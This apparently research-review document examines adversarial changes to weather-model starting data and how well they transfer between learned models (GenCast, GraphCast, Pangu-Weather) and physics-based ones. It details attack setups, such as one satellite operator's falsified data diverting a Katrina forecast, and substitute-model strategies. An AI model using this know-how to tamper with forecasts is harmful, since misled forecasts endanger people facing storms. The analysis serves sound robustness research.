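# Transfer of adversarial initial conditions between learned and physics-based weather models

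## Weather models, their starting data and how small changes are optimised

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the present temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a grid, which a computer model then carries forward in time. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, a small difference in the starting estimate can grow into a large one within days. A computer can use one model to search for a small change to the estimate that has a particular effect on the forecast, such as stronger wind over a chosen city. Researchers say that the change transfers when it also alters the forecast of a different model.

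GenCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on records of past weather, correctly predicts Hurricane Katrina's landfall near New Orleans when it starts from data for two and a half days before the storm's peak. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) computed a change to those data that lowered the predicted wind at the real landfall site and raised it at another spot. The change was only about one four-hundredth of the usual error of a short forecast, but the predicted storm left its track and missed New Orleans. If a forecaster gave the same altered data to a second model and its hurricane stayed on the original track, the disagreement might reveal the tampering, but comparing the forecasts would give no warning if the hurricane moved in both.

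### From observations to initial conditions

A forecast starts from its initial conditions, a gridded estimate of the atmosphere that meteorologists also call the analysis. This estimate draws on scattered reports from weather stations, balloons, ships and aircraft, and on satellite measurements of radiation, from which temperature and humidity have to be inferred. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), according to *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026).

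Data assimilation turns these reports into a grid. It begins with a short forecast from the previous analysis, which already covers every grid point, and adjusts that forecast towards the new measurements. In the usual formulation the computer looks for the state x that makes this sum smallest:

(x − b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − b) + (y − H(x))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − H(x))

Here b is the short forecast, y holds the observations, and H converts a gridded state into what the instruments would have measured. The matrices B and R hold the expected errors of the short forecast and of the observations. ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, applies this over a window of several hours and uses the forecast model to link measurements from different times.

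As an example of the weighting, suppose the short forecast gives 10 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 15 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees. The sum is smallest at 11 °C, which becomes the analysis. If someone falsified the thermometer reading by one degree, the analysis would shift by a fifth of a degree, or less if there were more unfalsified readings nearby. Imgrund and colleagues altered the finished grid directly and did not simulate this stage. They argued from the number of satellites in use that the operator of one satellite could cause a change as large as theirs.

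Different weather models can start from the same analysis. From 2023 until May 2026, ECMWF ran external AI models on its own data. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) reports that ECMWF was running four of them twice a day from the IFS analysis at the start of 2026. A World Meteorological Organization project tested the effect of sharing an analysis. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) collected ten-day forecasts for 122 dates in 2024, some started from each weather service's own analysis and some from ECMWF's. Every physics-based model from another service had smaller errors in mid-level temperature when it started from ECMWF's analysis, and the German model became indistinguishable from the IFS. Starting data that work well for one model evidently help others too. It is less clear whether adversarial starting data also transfer,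 because they are fitted to one model.

### Two ways of stepping forward

A physics-based model such as the IFS solves equations for air motion, heat and moisture on its grid. The version in WP-MIP advances 450 seconds at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps. Approximate formulas represent clouds and other processes too small for the grid. The Weather Research and Forecasting model (WRF) works the same way but usually covers a limited region and takes the weather at its edges from a global model.

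A learned model replaces the equations with a rule fitted to past data. GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state has 227 values at each of about a million grid points, or about 236 million numbers in all. The model then takes its prediction as input for the next step, and forty steps make a ten-day forecast. The developers fitted GraphCast's 36.7 million parameters by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the recorded weather, at first over a single step and later over twelve steps, or three days.

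GenCast forecasts in twelve-hour steps. At each step, the network starts from random noise and refines it into a weather map using the two preceding states. Different noise gives a different forecast, so users run the model several times to see how much the forecasts vary.

The table sets out the models that matter for transfer. A quarter of a degree is about 28 km at the equator.

| Model | Type | Developer | Training data | Grid | Input times |
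|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | learned, global | Google DeepMind | ERA5, 1979–2017 | 0.25° | 2, six hours apart |
| GenCast | learned, global, with random draws | Google DeepMind | ERA5, 1979–2018 | 0.25° (also 1°) | 2, twelve hours apart |
| Pangu-Weather | learned, global | Huawei | ERA5, 1979–2017 | 0.25° | 1 |
| FourCastNet | learned, global | Nvidia and partners | ERA5, 1979–2015 | 0.25° | 1 |
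| FuXi | learned, global | Fudan University | ERA5, 1979–2017 | 0.25° | 2, six hours apart |
| IFS | physics-based, global | ECMWF | none | about 0.1° | 1 |
| WRF | physics-based, mostly regional | US National Center for Atmospheric Research and partners | none | set by the user | 1, plus weather at the edges |

The differences in the last column make it harder to transfer a change between models. A change computed on GraphCast normally has two parts, one for the present and one for six hours earlier, and Pangu-Weather accepts only the first. GenCast's earlier part is for twelve hours before the present, a time GraphCast does not use. An experimenter therefore has to drop or rework part of the change, which may itself cause some of any loss of effect.

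### What the learned models share

All five learned models in the table were trained on the same archive, ERA5, which is ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF produced it by running data assimilation over decades of old observations, using the 2016 operational version of the IFS throughout. ERA5 therefore combines measurements with IFS forecasts, and the forecasts have more influence where measurements are sparse. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) warn in *WeatherBench 2*, a standard comparison of weather models, that ERA5's rainfall sometimes differs greatly from what rain gauges recorded.

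The dependence extends well beyond these five models. According to ECMWF's newsletter, the vast majority of learned forecasting systems rely on ERA5 and the IFS analysis for both training and starting data. Of the six learned models that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe, five trained on ERA5, four of those were then fine-tuned (trained further) on ECMWF analyses, and three follow GraphCast's design. All six minimise a squared error, which favours smooth maps with muted extremes. By day ten, all six have too little energy in wind patterns smaller than about 2,000 km.

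The shared training data makes any finding of transfer harder to interpret. If a change computed on GraphCast also works in Pangu-Weather, both models may have learned a real sensitivity of the atmosphere at that spot, or the same error from the same archive. A physics-based target is a better check, but the IFS is not fully independent because its forecasts went into ERA5.

Learned models with largely the same training data can still respond differently to the same change in initial conditions. Before ECMWF upgraded the IFS in May 2026, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues started the learned models from both the old and the new version of the analysis over two months. The upgrade improved the IFS's own forecasts. Forecasts from Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet hardly changed, while those from GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and ECMWF's own learned model got worse. GraphCast's day-six forecasts became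 colder and less accurate over north-eastern Europe and Russia, but Pangu-Weather's showed little of this change. The three models whose forecasts got worse had all been fine-tuned, which Ben Bouallègue and colleagues think made them more sensitive to the exact analysis they start from. Nobody had optimised this change in the analysis, however, and two-month averages show little about a single storm.

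The weather services now have learned models of their own in daily use:

- ECMWF runs the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), as a single forecast and as an ensemble, meaning a set of forecasts with slight differences. ECMWF (2026) put version 2 of both into operation on 12 May 2026. The ensemble version trained on ERA5 for 1979–2022 and then on more recent ECMWF analyses, and it starts from the same initial conditions as the IFS, according to ECMWF's technical notes.
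- The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) lists three systems as operational: NOAA's AIGFS, the ensemble AIGEFS, and a hybrid that pools the learned ensemble with the physics-based one. They grew out of its EAGLE project, whose models are, by NOAA's account, fine-tuned versions of GraphCast.
- Germany's Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD) started AICON on 2 March 2026. It trained the model on 15 years of global weather that it had analysed with its own physics-based system, ICON, as DWD's *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026) explains.

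Experiments on GraphCast are therefore fairly directly relevant to the models NOAA runs, though fine-tuning may have changed how those models respond. AICON would be an unusually informative target model because it did not learn from ERA5. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype learned model that forecasts directly from observations. That model is outside the scope of this question because it has no analysis to alter.

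### How a computer finds the change

Write x for the initial conditions, d for the change to them, and M for the model run out to some lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). J turns the resulting forecast into a single number, and e is the largest size that d may have. The problem is then to

maximise J(M(x + d)) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e

A solution d is an optimised perturbation. J can be quite narrow. In one example from Imgrund and colleagues, J is the lowest wind speed anywhere in a small box around London, which an attacker would want to increase.

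Trying out one input value at a time would take hundreds of millions of forecasts. The gradient avoids this. It is the list of rates at which J changes with each input value, and one backward pass through the forecast yields all of them together. The computer first runs the forecast forward and keeps the intermediate states. It then asks how J depends on the final state, how the final state depends on the one before, and so on back to the start. If Mₖ is the matrix of derivatives of step k, and there are K steps, the chain rule gives

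gradient = M₁ᵀ M₂ᵀ … M_Kᵀ ∇J

and the computer works through the product from the right, last step first. For a learned model the software already exists, because training relies on the same backward pass to adjust the parameters. Physics-based models need a separate program for it, an adjoint model.

When d is very small, the change in J is close to the sum of each input change times its gradient. If no value may move by more than e, J rises most when every value moves by exactly e, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative. J then rises by about e times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. With hundreds of millions of terms, that sum can be large even though each change is small enough to be mistaken for instrument noise.

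The approximation holds only near the starting point, so the search proceeds in rounds. Each round takes a step along the gradient, scales d back if it exceeds the limit, reruns the forecast and computes a new gradient. Imgrund and colleagues used fifty rounds and set a separate limit for each weather variable, requiring the changes to average zero over the grid and their standard deviation to stay below a threshold. Other researchers add up the changes as a form of energy, or scale each by the typical error of the analysis. These choices matter when comparing experiments, because two perturbations of nominally equal size may differ greatly in plausibility.

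The optimisation problem involves only the model M, not the real atmosphere, so the search returns whatever change works best in M, whether it relies on a flaw in M or a true sensitivity of the weather. This makes it worth testing the same perturbation d in another model. The perturbation is computed on the source model and tested on the target model. The transfer ratio is its effect in the target divided by its effect in the source.

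### Attack, correction and error growth

Researchers have solved this problem for three quite different purposes, and the purpose lies in the choice of J.

In an attack, the attacker chooses J to favour a false forecast, such as one in which a hurricane misses a city it will actually hit. The small change to the starting data found by optimising J is called an adversarial perturbation.

In a correction, J rewards agreement between the forecast and the weather that followed, so a correction can be computed only in hindsight. Corrections are usually used to find out how much of a failed forecast's error better starting data could have removed. They can mislead, because the search may alter accurate initial conditions to cancel an error in the model.

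The third purpose is to find the error that grows fastest. J is then the size of the difference between the changed and unchanged forecasts, ‖M(x + d) − M(x)‖, whatever its direction. Meteorologists call the solution a conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP). They use it to study which uncertainties in the analysis degrade the forecast most, for instance to decide where extra measurements ahead of a typhoon would help most. Forecasting centres have long used a simplified, linear version to generate the slightly different starting states of an ensemble.

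Most of the evidence on transfer comes from corrections and from searches for fast-growing errors. It applies only partly to attacks, although all three use the same method. A correction moves the forecast towards weather that happened, and a second competent model may already tend towards the same forecast. A correction that transfers well is therefore weak evidence that an attack of the same size, which moves the forecast towards weather that did not happen, would also transfer.

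## How transfer is measured and what it can show

If a perturbation raises the forecast wind over a city by 10 metres per second in the source model and by 3 in the target, the transfer ratio is 0.3. A ratio near 1 means the perturbation changes the target's forecast about as much as the source's. A negative ratio means it shifts the target's forecast in the opposite direction.

The effect of a correction is usually the percentage by which it reduces forecast error, so the ratio depends on how error is measured. Suppose a correction reduces root-mean-square error by 50% in the source model and 10% in the target, which gives a ratio of 0.2. The same correction reduces mean squared error by 75% and 19%, which gives a ratio of about 0.25. This alone makes ratios from different experiments only roughly comparable.

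### Two controls

Any change to the starting data alters a chaotic forecast somewhat, so an experimenter needs to know how much an unoptimised change would alter it. One control is to run the target model with a random perturbation of the same size.

Comparisons between optimised perturbations and random noise depend on the kind of noise used. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, added independent noise at each grid point to GraphCast's height field and compared the forecasts with and without it. The difference shrank at first and began doubling daily only from about day three. An optimised perturbation with broad, smooth patterns could have a larger effect than such noise simply because it is smooth. Random noise with the same mix of spatial scales would be a fairer control, as would a perturbation optimised for a different date.

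The other control is the target's own optimised perturbation, computed under the same size limit. It shows how far the target's forecast can move. In the wind example, if this perturbation adds only 4 metres per second, the 3 metres per second added by the source's perturbation is close to the maximum, and the ratio of 0.3 makes transfer look weaker than it is.

This control requires the target's gradient, which is often unavailable. Vonich and Hakim (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* that Pangu-Weather's public code runs forecasts but does not compute gradients.

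### What changes when a perturbation moves

The number of input times is only one of the mismatches between models. When Vonich and Hakim moved corrections from GraphCast to Pangu-Weather, they had to make several changes:

- They interpolated the fields from a 1° grid to a 0.25° grid, which adds some error of its own.
- They left out vertical velocity and precipitation, because Pangu-Weather has no input for them.
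- They passed on only one of GraphCast's two input times, and so lost the correction's adjustment to how fast the weather was changing.

To keep the comparison fair, Pangu-Weather's uncorrected forecasts started from ERA5 data interpolated from the same coarse grid, so the interpolation affects both sets of forecasts.

In their later experiments, Vonich and Hakim found that Pangu-Weather's uncorrected Z500 forecasts had on average 14 metres less error than GraphCast's, which left less for a correction to remove. In the 2025 experiment, error at day four fell by 62% in GraphCast and by 21% in Pangu-Weather, about a third as much, but some of the shortfall may come from the conversion and from Pangu-Weather's lower uncorrected error.

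An experimenter can estimate the conversion loss by rerunning the source model with only the parts of the perturbation that the target model accepts. If the effect in the source drops from 10 metres per second to 5, and the effect in the target is 3, the fair comparison is between 3 and 5.

### A worked example

A made-up case, with perturbations small enough for the linear approximation to hold, shows how the ratio and the controls fit together. Let a be the gradient of J in model A and b the gradient in model B. A perturbation d changes J by a·d in A and by b·d in B, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Suppose that

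a = s + p_A and b = s + p_B

Both models share the sensitivity s, while p_A and p_B are each private to one model. Let s have length 1, let p_A and p_B each have length 2, and let all three be at right angles to one another, so that the dot product of any two is zero. Then a and b each have length √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24.

Among all perturbations of size e, the best one for A points along a, so d = e·a/|a|. Its effects are:

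- in A: e|a| = 2.24e
- in B: e(a·b)/|a| = e/2.24 = 0.447e

Only s contributes to a·b, which is why the effect in B is so much smaller. The transfer ratio is 0.447/2.24 = 0.2.

If the starting data consist of 10,000 independent numbers, a random perturbation of the same size typically has an effect in B of e|b|/√10,000, or 0.022e. The perturbation computed on A has twenty times that effect, even though it has lost four-fifths of its effect in moving to B. A perturbation can therefore transfer weakly and still have a much larger effect than noise, so reporting only one of these results can mislead readers.

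The advantage over noise is also easy to obtain. It equals the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, here 0.2, times the square root of the number of inputs. GraphCast has 236 million inputs, and the square root of that is about 15,000, so a cosine of 0.001 would give a fifteenfold advantage over independent noise. Neighbouring values in real weather data vary together, so the effective number of inputs is much smaller, but an advantage over noise is still easy to obtain.

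Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the general form of this result for classifiers such as malware detectors. In the linear approximation, the cosine is the effect of the source's perturbation in the target divided by the effect of the target's own best perturbation. In the example, the cosine equals the transfer ratio only because a and b have the same length. If B were twice as sensitive to everything, the transfer ratio would double to 0.4. The effect of B's own best perturbation would also double, so the cosine would stay at 0.2. Running the target's own best perturbation as a control therefore distinguishes a target that shares the source's weak points from one that is just sensitive in general.

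The linear approximation becomes inaccurate for larger perturbations and long lead times. Demontis and colleagues also showed that if the source model responds irregularly to its inputs, the search can settle on a peak that exists only in that model. Searching for many rounds probably makes this more likely.

### Shared truth and shared error

The part that transfers, s, is what A and B have in common, but it may not match the real atmosphere. We can write s = t + c, where t is the real atmosphere's sensitivity and c is an error that both models make. We assume that t and c are at right angles, that their squared lengths add up to 1, and that the parts unique to each model are pure error.

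The perturbation computed on A would change the real weather by 0.40e if t makes up nine-tenths of the squared length, but by only 0.045e if t makes up one-tenth. Its effect in B is 0.447e in both cases, so no experiment on A and B alone can distinguish them, however many dates it covers.

Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that this limit applies to their own corrections. They write that a change that helps both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather is more general than one that helps only GraphCast, but that biases in ERA5 and errors common to the models could still explain the improvement. They conclude that to show the corrected conditions are a better estimate of the atmosphere, they would need independent observations and more models.

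Learned models share much of their error. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, ran ten learned models on 30 dates and split their Z500 errors into the average error of all ten models and each model's departure from it. The average accounted for about 50% of the error variance at day one and 62% around day eight. If the models' errors were unrelated, it would account for 10%.

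Garg and colleagues think this suggests that the atmosphere's unpredictability limits all the models. They may be right, but all ten forecasts started from ERA5, most of the models were also trained on it, and the comparison deliberately excluded physics-based models. Errors in the shared data could produce the same figure. Similar forecast errors also don't prove that the models have similar gradients, which transfer depends on.

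If a third, physics-based model had none of the common error c, the perturbation from A would change its forecast by 0.40e in one case and 0.045e in the other, which would resolve the ambiguity. In practice, though, a physics-based model can share errors with learned models through the analysis.

Privé and Errico (2013), in *The role of model and initial condition error in numerical weather forecasting*, showed how model errors get into an analysis. They used a long run of ECMWF's model in place of the real atmosphere, so that they knew the truth exactly, and fed simulated observations of it to NASA's forecasting system. With a realistic set of observations, the analysis kept significant error from systematic faults in NASA's model. Error-free balloon soundings at every other grid point cut the analysis error by 50–60% outside the tropics and by 60–80% within them, but real observations are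 far sparser.

ERA5 presumably carries some of the IFS's faults, and a learned model may have picked them up in training. If so, the IFS would respond to a perturbation that exploits those faults much as the learned model does, and the transfer would seem to confirm the learned model's response.

Different models can also make similar errors when they start from the same analysis. In *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations*, Magnusson, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran a US physics-based model every fifth day for a year, once from ECMWF's analysis and once from the US weather service's. They compared the results with both centres' own forecasts. Over Europe and the south-east Pacific, Z500 errors were most strongly correlated between forecasts that shared an analysis. Over the contiguous United States, sharing a model mattered more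 than sharing an analysis.

Magnusson and colleagues scored all the forecasts against the analysis of a third centre, the UK Met Office, to avoid favouring any of them. The same precaution would help with corrections, because a correction that moves a forecast towards a bias in ERA5 counts as an improvement if ERA5 is also the reference for scoring.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

A perturbation that works in its source model may exploit a real sensitivity of the atmosphere, an error the model learned from its training data, an error caused by the model's design, or an error specific to that one trained model. These explanations predict different patterns of transfer across target models. The table assumes that the perturbation is converted to each target without error.

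| What the perturbation exploits | Same design and data, retrained from a new random start | Different design, same training data | Same design, different training data | Physics-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sensitivity | transfers | transfers | transfers | transfers |
| Error from training data | transfers | transfers | fails | fails, though perhaps not in the IFS |
| Error from design | transfers | fails | transfers | fails |
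| Error private to the source | fails | fails | fails | fails |

"Design" here has to include the training method as well as the layout of the network. Garg and colleagues cite work by other researchers in which changing only the error measure used to train GraphCast reduced the size of the smallest features it could represent properly from 1,250 km to 160 km. Models trained to minimise squared error may therefore share weaknesses even if their networks have very different layouts.

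If an adversarial initial condition found with GraphCast transfers to Pangu-Weather, that rules out only errors that come from model design or are specific to GraphCast. Transfer from FuXi to WRF, a physics-based model, is a stronger test of whether the atmosphere itself is sensitive to the perturbation.

More than one explanation can apply to the same perturbation, and the ratios should then fall step by step as the models share less with the source. For example, a perturbation might have a ratio of 0.8 in a retrained copy of the source, 0.3 in a different design with the same training data, and 0.2 in a physics-based model. If the effects added linearly and the shared parts were equally strong in every model, 20% of the original effect would be specific to the source, 50% would come from the design, and 10% from the training data. The remaining 20% would be real sensitivity or an error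 that the physics-based model shares.

### When a perturbation fails to transfer

A perturbation may fail to transfer because the target model is flawed, so a failed transfer does not prove that the perturbation exploited a flaw in the source. If source model A has correctly learned that a storm's track depends on humidity in a certain region, and target model B has not, then A's perturbation will have little effect in B.

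Good physics-based models disagree in this way too. Magnusson and colleagues found that the US model and the IFS, started from the same ECMWF analysis, had diverged considerably over central North America after 30 hours. They diverged fastest when low-pressure troughs crossed the Rocky Mountains, probably because the two models calculate the drag of mountains on the wind differently. Their overall errors at days five to seven were similar, so the disagreement is no reason to call either one the wrong model. A perturbation upstream of the Rockies could still transfer poorly between them.

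The target may also damp the perturbation before it can grow. Learned models strongly damp noise, and Vonich and Hakim note that fine-grained changes to the initial conditions can largely vanish in GraphCast's first step. Because such changes barely affect the source's forecast, the search does little to remove them, and they can end up in the final perturbation. Vonich and Hakim added a penalty on small-scale noise to keep them out. A target with a different grid or time step may damp other scales, including ones that affected the source's forecast.

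Measuring the perturbation's size in the target model after each of the first few steps would show whether damping explains a failed transfer. If the perturbation disappears immediately, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the two models share a sensitivity.

### Evidence from image models

Researchers have run transfer experiments on image classifiers for much longer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial changes to images work because they alter patterns that help predict the right label but make no sense to people. In one experiment they altered images so that a classifier mislabelled them, then trained a new classifier on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new classifier still did fairly well on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the alterations must have contained useful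 information. Their argument would explain transfer, since different networks trained on similar data learn the same patterns.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of a classifier that differed only in their random starting parameters, then tested whether input changes computed to fool the original also affected the copies. When the changes were very small, a sizeable share hardly affected the copies. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular trained network. Larger changes mostly exploited patterns in the data and also affected the copies.

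If weather models behave similarly, the ratio may depend on the size of the perturbation, so a result for a tiny perturbation might not hold for a larger one. Retraining a weather model several times takes a lot of computation, but it would be the most direct way to measure how much of a perturbation's effect is specific to the model it was designed for.

The most systematic evidence on what makes attacks transfer comes from deepfake detectors, which classify images as real or manipulated. For *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors by combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (general training before the actual task) and five sets of training images. They altered 2,000 fake images to fool each detector and tested the altered images on the other 59, giving 3,540 ordered pairs of source and target.

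They first checked that the attacks worked on the source models, where more than 99% succeeded on average, and they counted only images that the target model had classified correctly before the attack. The two attacks were AutoAttack, a standard combination of methods, and CW-EOT, which searches for changes that still work after small random rotations, shifts and added noise. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when source and target shared a property and the other measured properties were held equal.

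| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22 | 13 |
| Pretraining | 9 | 21 |
| Training images | 3 | 19 |
| Broad type of network only | 4 | 7 |

Both shared design and shared training data raised transfer, but their relative importance depended on the attack. A weather perturbation restricted to broad, smooth patterns may resemble CW-EOT more than AutoAttack, in which case shared training on ERA5 would matter a good deal. This inference extrapolates from yes-or-no decisions about faces to continuous forecasts. The effect of pretraining is perhaps more directly relevant. Fine-tuning evidently did not remove the weaknesses that detectors had inherited from pretraining, which gives some reason to expect that attacks computed on GraphCast would transfer to NOAA's fine-tuned versions.

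Averaged over all sources, the transferred attacks succeeded only 7% of the time with AutoAttack and 20% with CW-EOT. But when Mamede and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if either attack succeeded from any eligible source, the rate rose to 64%, even though they excluded sources with the target's exact design or its complete set of manipulated training images. Weak transfer from one source is therefore poor evidence that a target is safe. Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that testing every possible source is infeasible, and propose using some that closely resemble the target and some that do not. For Pangu-Weather, that would mean trying perturbations from a retrained copy of the model as well as from GraphCast.

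## Attacks on GenCast and their effect on GraphCast

Imgrund and colleagues tried their attack only on GenCast, so their results don't show whether the altered data would mislead any other model. A year later, *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) used the same attack to compute perturbations on GenCast, then started GraphCast from the altered data. This seems to be the first direct test of whether an adversarial perturbation transfers between two global weather models. GraphCast's forecasts changed about half as much as GenCast's.

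### The attack on GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues assume that the attacker has a full copy of GenCast, which is realistic because Google DeepMind has published the model's parameters. The attacker also controls the data from one polar-orbiting satellite. Such satellites scan the whole Earth about every 12 hours, so the attacker can make tiny changes across the entire grid instead of concentrating them near the target. The attacker perturbs both of GenCast's input states to change the forecast for two days later, four GenCast steps ahead. The experiments all use the 1° version of the model, in which one state holds more than five million values.

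GenCast's random draws make the gradient hard to compute. Each step takes about 40 passes through the network to refine the noise, and a backward pass through four such steps would take far too much computation. Imgrund and colleagues replaced the 40 passes with two, one at a high noise level, where changing the starting data can alter the forecast substantially, and one at a low level, where the effect is minor. With the cruder approximation that GenCast's developers used for training, the attack had only 59% as much effect on wind, 72% as much on temperature and 34% as much on rain as it did with the two passes.

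The search used the shortened version of GenCast, but the results were measured on its ordinary forecasts, using the median of five with different noise. A perturbation that worked only for one random draw would have failed this test. The search may therefore produce perturbations that are a little less specialised than those computed on a model without random draws, such as GraphCast. In Mamede and colleagues' study of deepfake detectors, the attack that searched with random variations also transferred better than the one without them.

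For the main experiment, Imgrund and colleagues drew 100 cities at random from the world's 1,000 most populous and gave each a random date in 2022. They ran separate attacks on wind, temperature and rain. At the largest permitted size, the perturbations raised the forecast wind by 30.7 metres per second on average, the temperature by 24.6 °C and 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm. Perturbations about a third of that size pushed wind and temperature forecasts past the threshold for extreme weather, and rain took less than a fifth. Two older attacks, designed for other models that generate their output from noise, never reached the threshold for wind or rain.

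The attacks also hid three real events. The altered forecast for Cyclone Amphan, which struck India and Bangladesh in 2020, was believable, with the storm dropping its rain over the sea and weakening before it reached land. The altered forecast for the European heatwave of 2006 was not believable, because it put temperatures around the North Sea at between 5 and 10 °C. The search had minimised temperature only in the eastern part of the heatwave, but the cooling spread well beyond it. In the altered Katrina forecast, the storm's low-pressure centre moved along with its winds, although the search did not consider pressure.

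Such a cold North Sea in a heatwave, or an average warming of 24.6 °C within two days, looks more like an error in GenCast than a real sensitivity of the atmosphere. If it is an error specific to GenCast, much of the effect should disappear in another model. Imgrund and colleagues did not check this or run GenCast with random noise of the same size.

### How small the perturbation is

Imgrund and colleagues limit the "increase in noise" to 0.25% of the background error, which is the typical error of the short forecast that data assimilation starts from. They estimate that one satellite accounts for roughly 1% of the observation error, because about 100 satellites feed ECMWF's analysis, and they chose a lower figure to be cautious. The limit applies to the size of the changes, and the attack alters values all over the grid, so the abstract's mention of changing less than 0.1% of the measurements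 is easy to misread.

The limit could mean that the perturbation may be at most 0.25% of the background error, or that it may raise the total noise by at most 0.25%. The second reading allows a perturbation of about 7% of the background error, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and √(1 + 0.07²) is about 1.00245.

The larger figure seems more likely. Ueyama and colleagues set their limit at 0.07 "in normalized units" and say that they follow the original implementation, though they do not define the units. A perturbation of one four-hundredth would also be far too small for the statistical test described by Imgrund and colleagues to detect, yet the test detected most of the cruder attacks. If the larger figure is right, the 2025 and 2026 limits differ only in how the papers express them. The perturbation that diverted the Katrina forecast would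 then be up to 28 times larger than the headline figure, though still well within the ordinary error of a short forecast.

### Attacking a model whose parameters are secret

An attacker without the model's parameters cannot compute its gradient. The usual alternative is to try many inputs and watch how the output changes, but a weather service runs its model on a fixed schedule. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 trials, very few for this kind of attack, would take 500 days on a model that runs every 12 hours.

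Imgrund and colleagues consider a substitute model more feasible. An attacker who regularly sees the target's forecasts could train an imitation of it, compute the perturbation on the imitation and rely on the perturbation transferring to the target. This would also be slow, because the attacker cannot choose the inputs the imitation learns from. They did not try it. The public GraphCast might serve as a substitute for NOAA's fine-tuned versions.

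The attacker must also prepare the perturbation before the analysis exists, so Imgrund and colleagues suggest working from a forecast of the analysis. The perturbation must then still work on slightly different starting data, after data assimilation has blended the falsified measurements with all the others. Any effect lost at these stages would add to the loss from moving to another model.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) made a substitute work in a simpler setting. Their closed system was TempestExtremes, which uses fixed rules to find cyclone tracks in a finished forecast. They trained a neural network to imitate its output and used the network's gradient to alter GraphCast's forecasts. For ten major storms, TempestExtremes then reported 75% of the false tracks they were aiming for, compared with 65% when they altered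 GraphCast's starting data instead. However, a few fixed rules are much easier to imitate than a weather model, and GraphCast was the only weather model in the experiment.

### Moving perturbations from GenCast to GraphCast

Ueyama and colleagues work on weather control and were looking for changes to the atmosphere that might one day weaken a dangerous rainstorm, not for ways to deceive forecasters. They used the attack on GenCast as a comparison for their own method. But both methods push the forecast away from weather that really happened, as an attacker would, so we can learn more about attacks from this experiment than from the transfer of a correction.

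The attacks on GenCast targeted 219 events in 2022 in which 12-hour rainfall on land exceeded the normal amount for the date by about 67 mm. These were all the such events that GenCast had forecast. The goal of each attack was to reduce the forecast rain inside a box extending two degrees in every direction from the event.

The perturbation changed only temperature and wind, and only in the later of the two input states. That state was itself a 12-hour GenCast forecast, because an intervention would take time to prepare. Rain was measured over the next 12 hours. The attack could alter fewer values than in the 2025 experiments and had a quarter of the time to take effect.

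Their own method steers GenCast while it is producing the state to be altered. GenCast refines the map in 20 steps. At each step except the last, the computer

1. takes the current rough version of the map and makes a quick approximate forecast from it,
2. computes how the rain in the box depends on each value in the map,
3. shifts the map slightly in the direction that reduces the rain, and returns it to GenCast for the next refinement.

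Each shift replaces the map z with z − λ∇L, where L is the average rain in the box and λ sets the strength. The perturbation is the difference between the finished maps with and without these shifts. Because GenCast refines the map after each shift, it can smooth away features that do not resemble the weather in its training data. An ordinary attack adds its changes to the finished map, with no later step to correct them.

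To test transfer, Ueyama and colleagues added each perturbation to the same state, ran GraphCast for two six-hour steps and summed the rainfall. The table gives the average reduction in rainfall inside the box. The success rate is the share of grid points with extreme rain in the unaltered forecast that fall below the threshold in the altered one.

| Perturbation | Rain reduction, GenCast | Rain reduction, GraphCast | Transfer ratio | Success rate, GenCast | Success rate, GraphCast |
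|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.949 | 0.477 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.808 |
| Guided, λ = 1,000 | 0.314 | 0.152 | 0.48 | 0.782 | 0.425 |
| Guided, λ = 2,500 | 0.541 | 0.297 | 0.55 | 0.942 | 0.673 |
| Guided, λ = 5,000 | 0.720 | 0.434 | 0.60 | 0.997 | 0.808 |
| Guided, λ = 7,500 | 0.803 | 0.512 | 0.64 | 1.000 | 0.874 |
| Guided, λ = 10,000 | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.66 | 1.000 | 0.888 |

At its strongest setting, the guided method removes less rain than the attack in GenCast but more in GraphCast. Its perturbations are also smaller than the attack's at every strength. This is good evidence that guided perturbations transfer better, and it does not depend on how one calculates the ratio.

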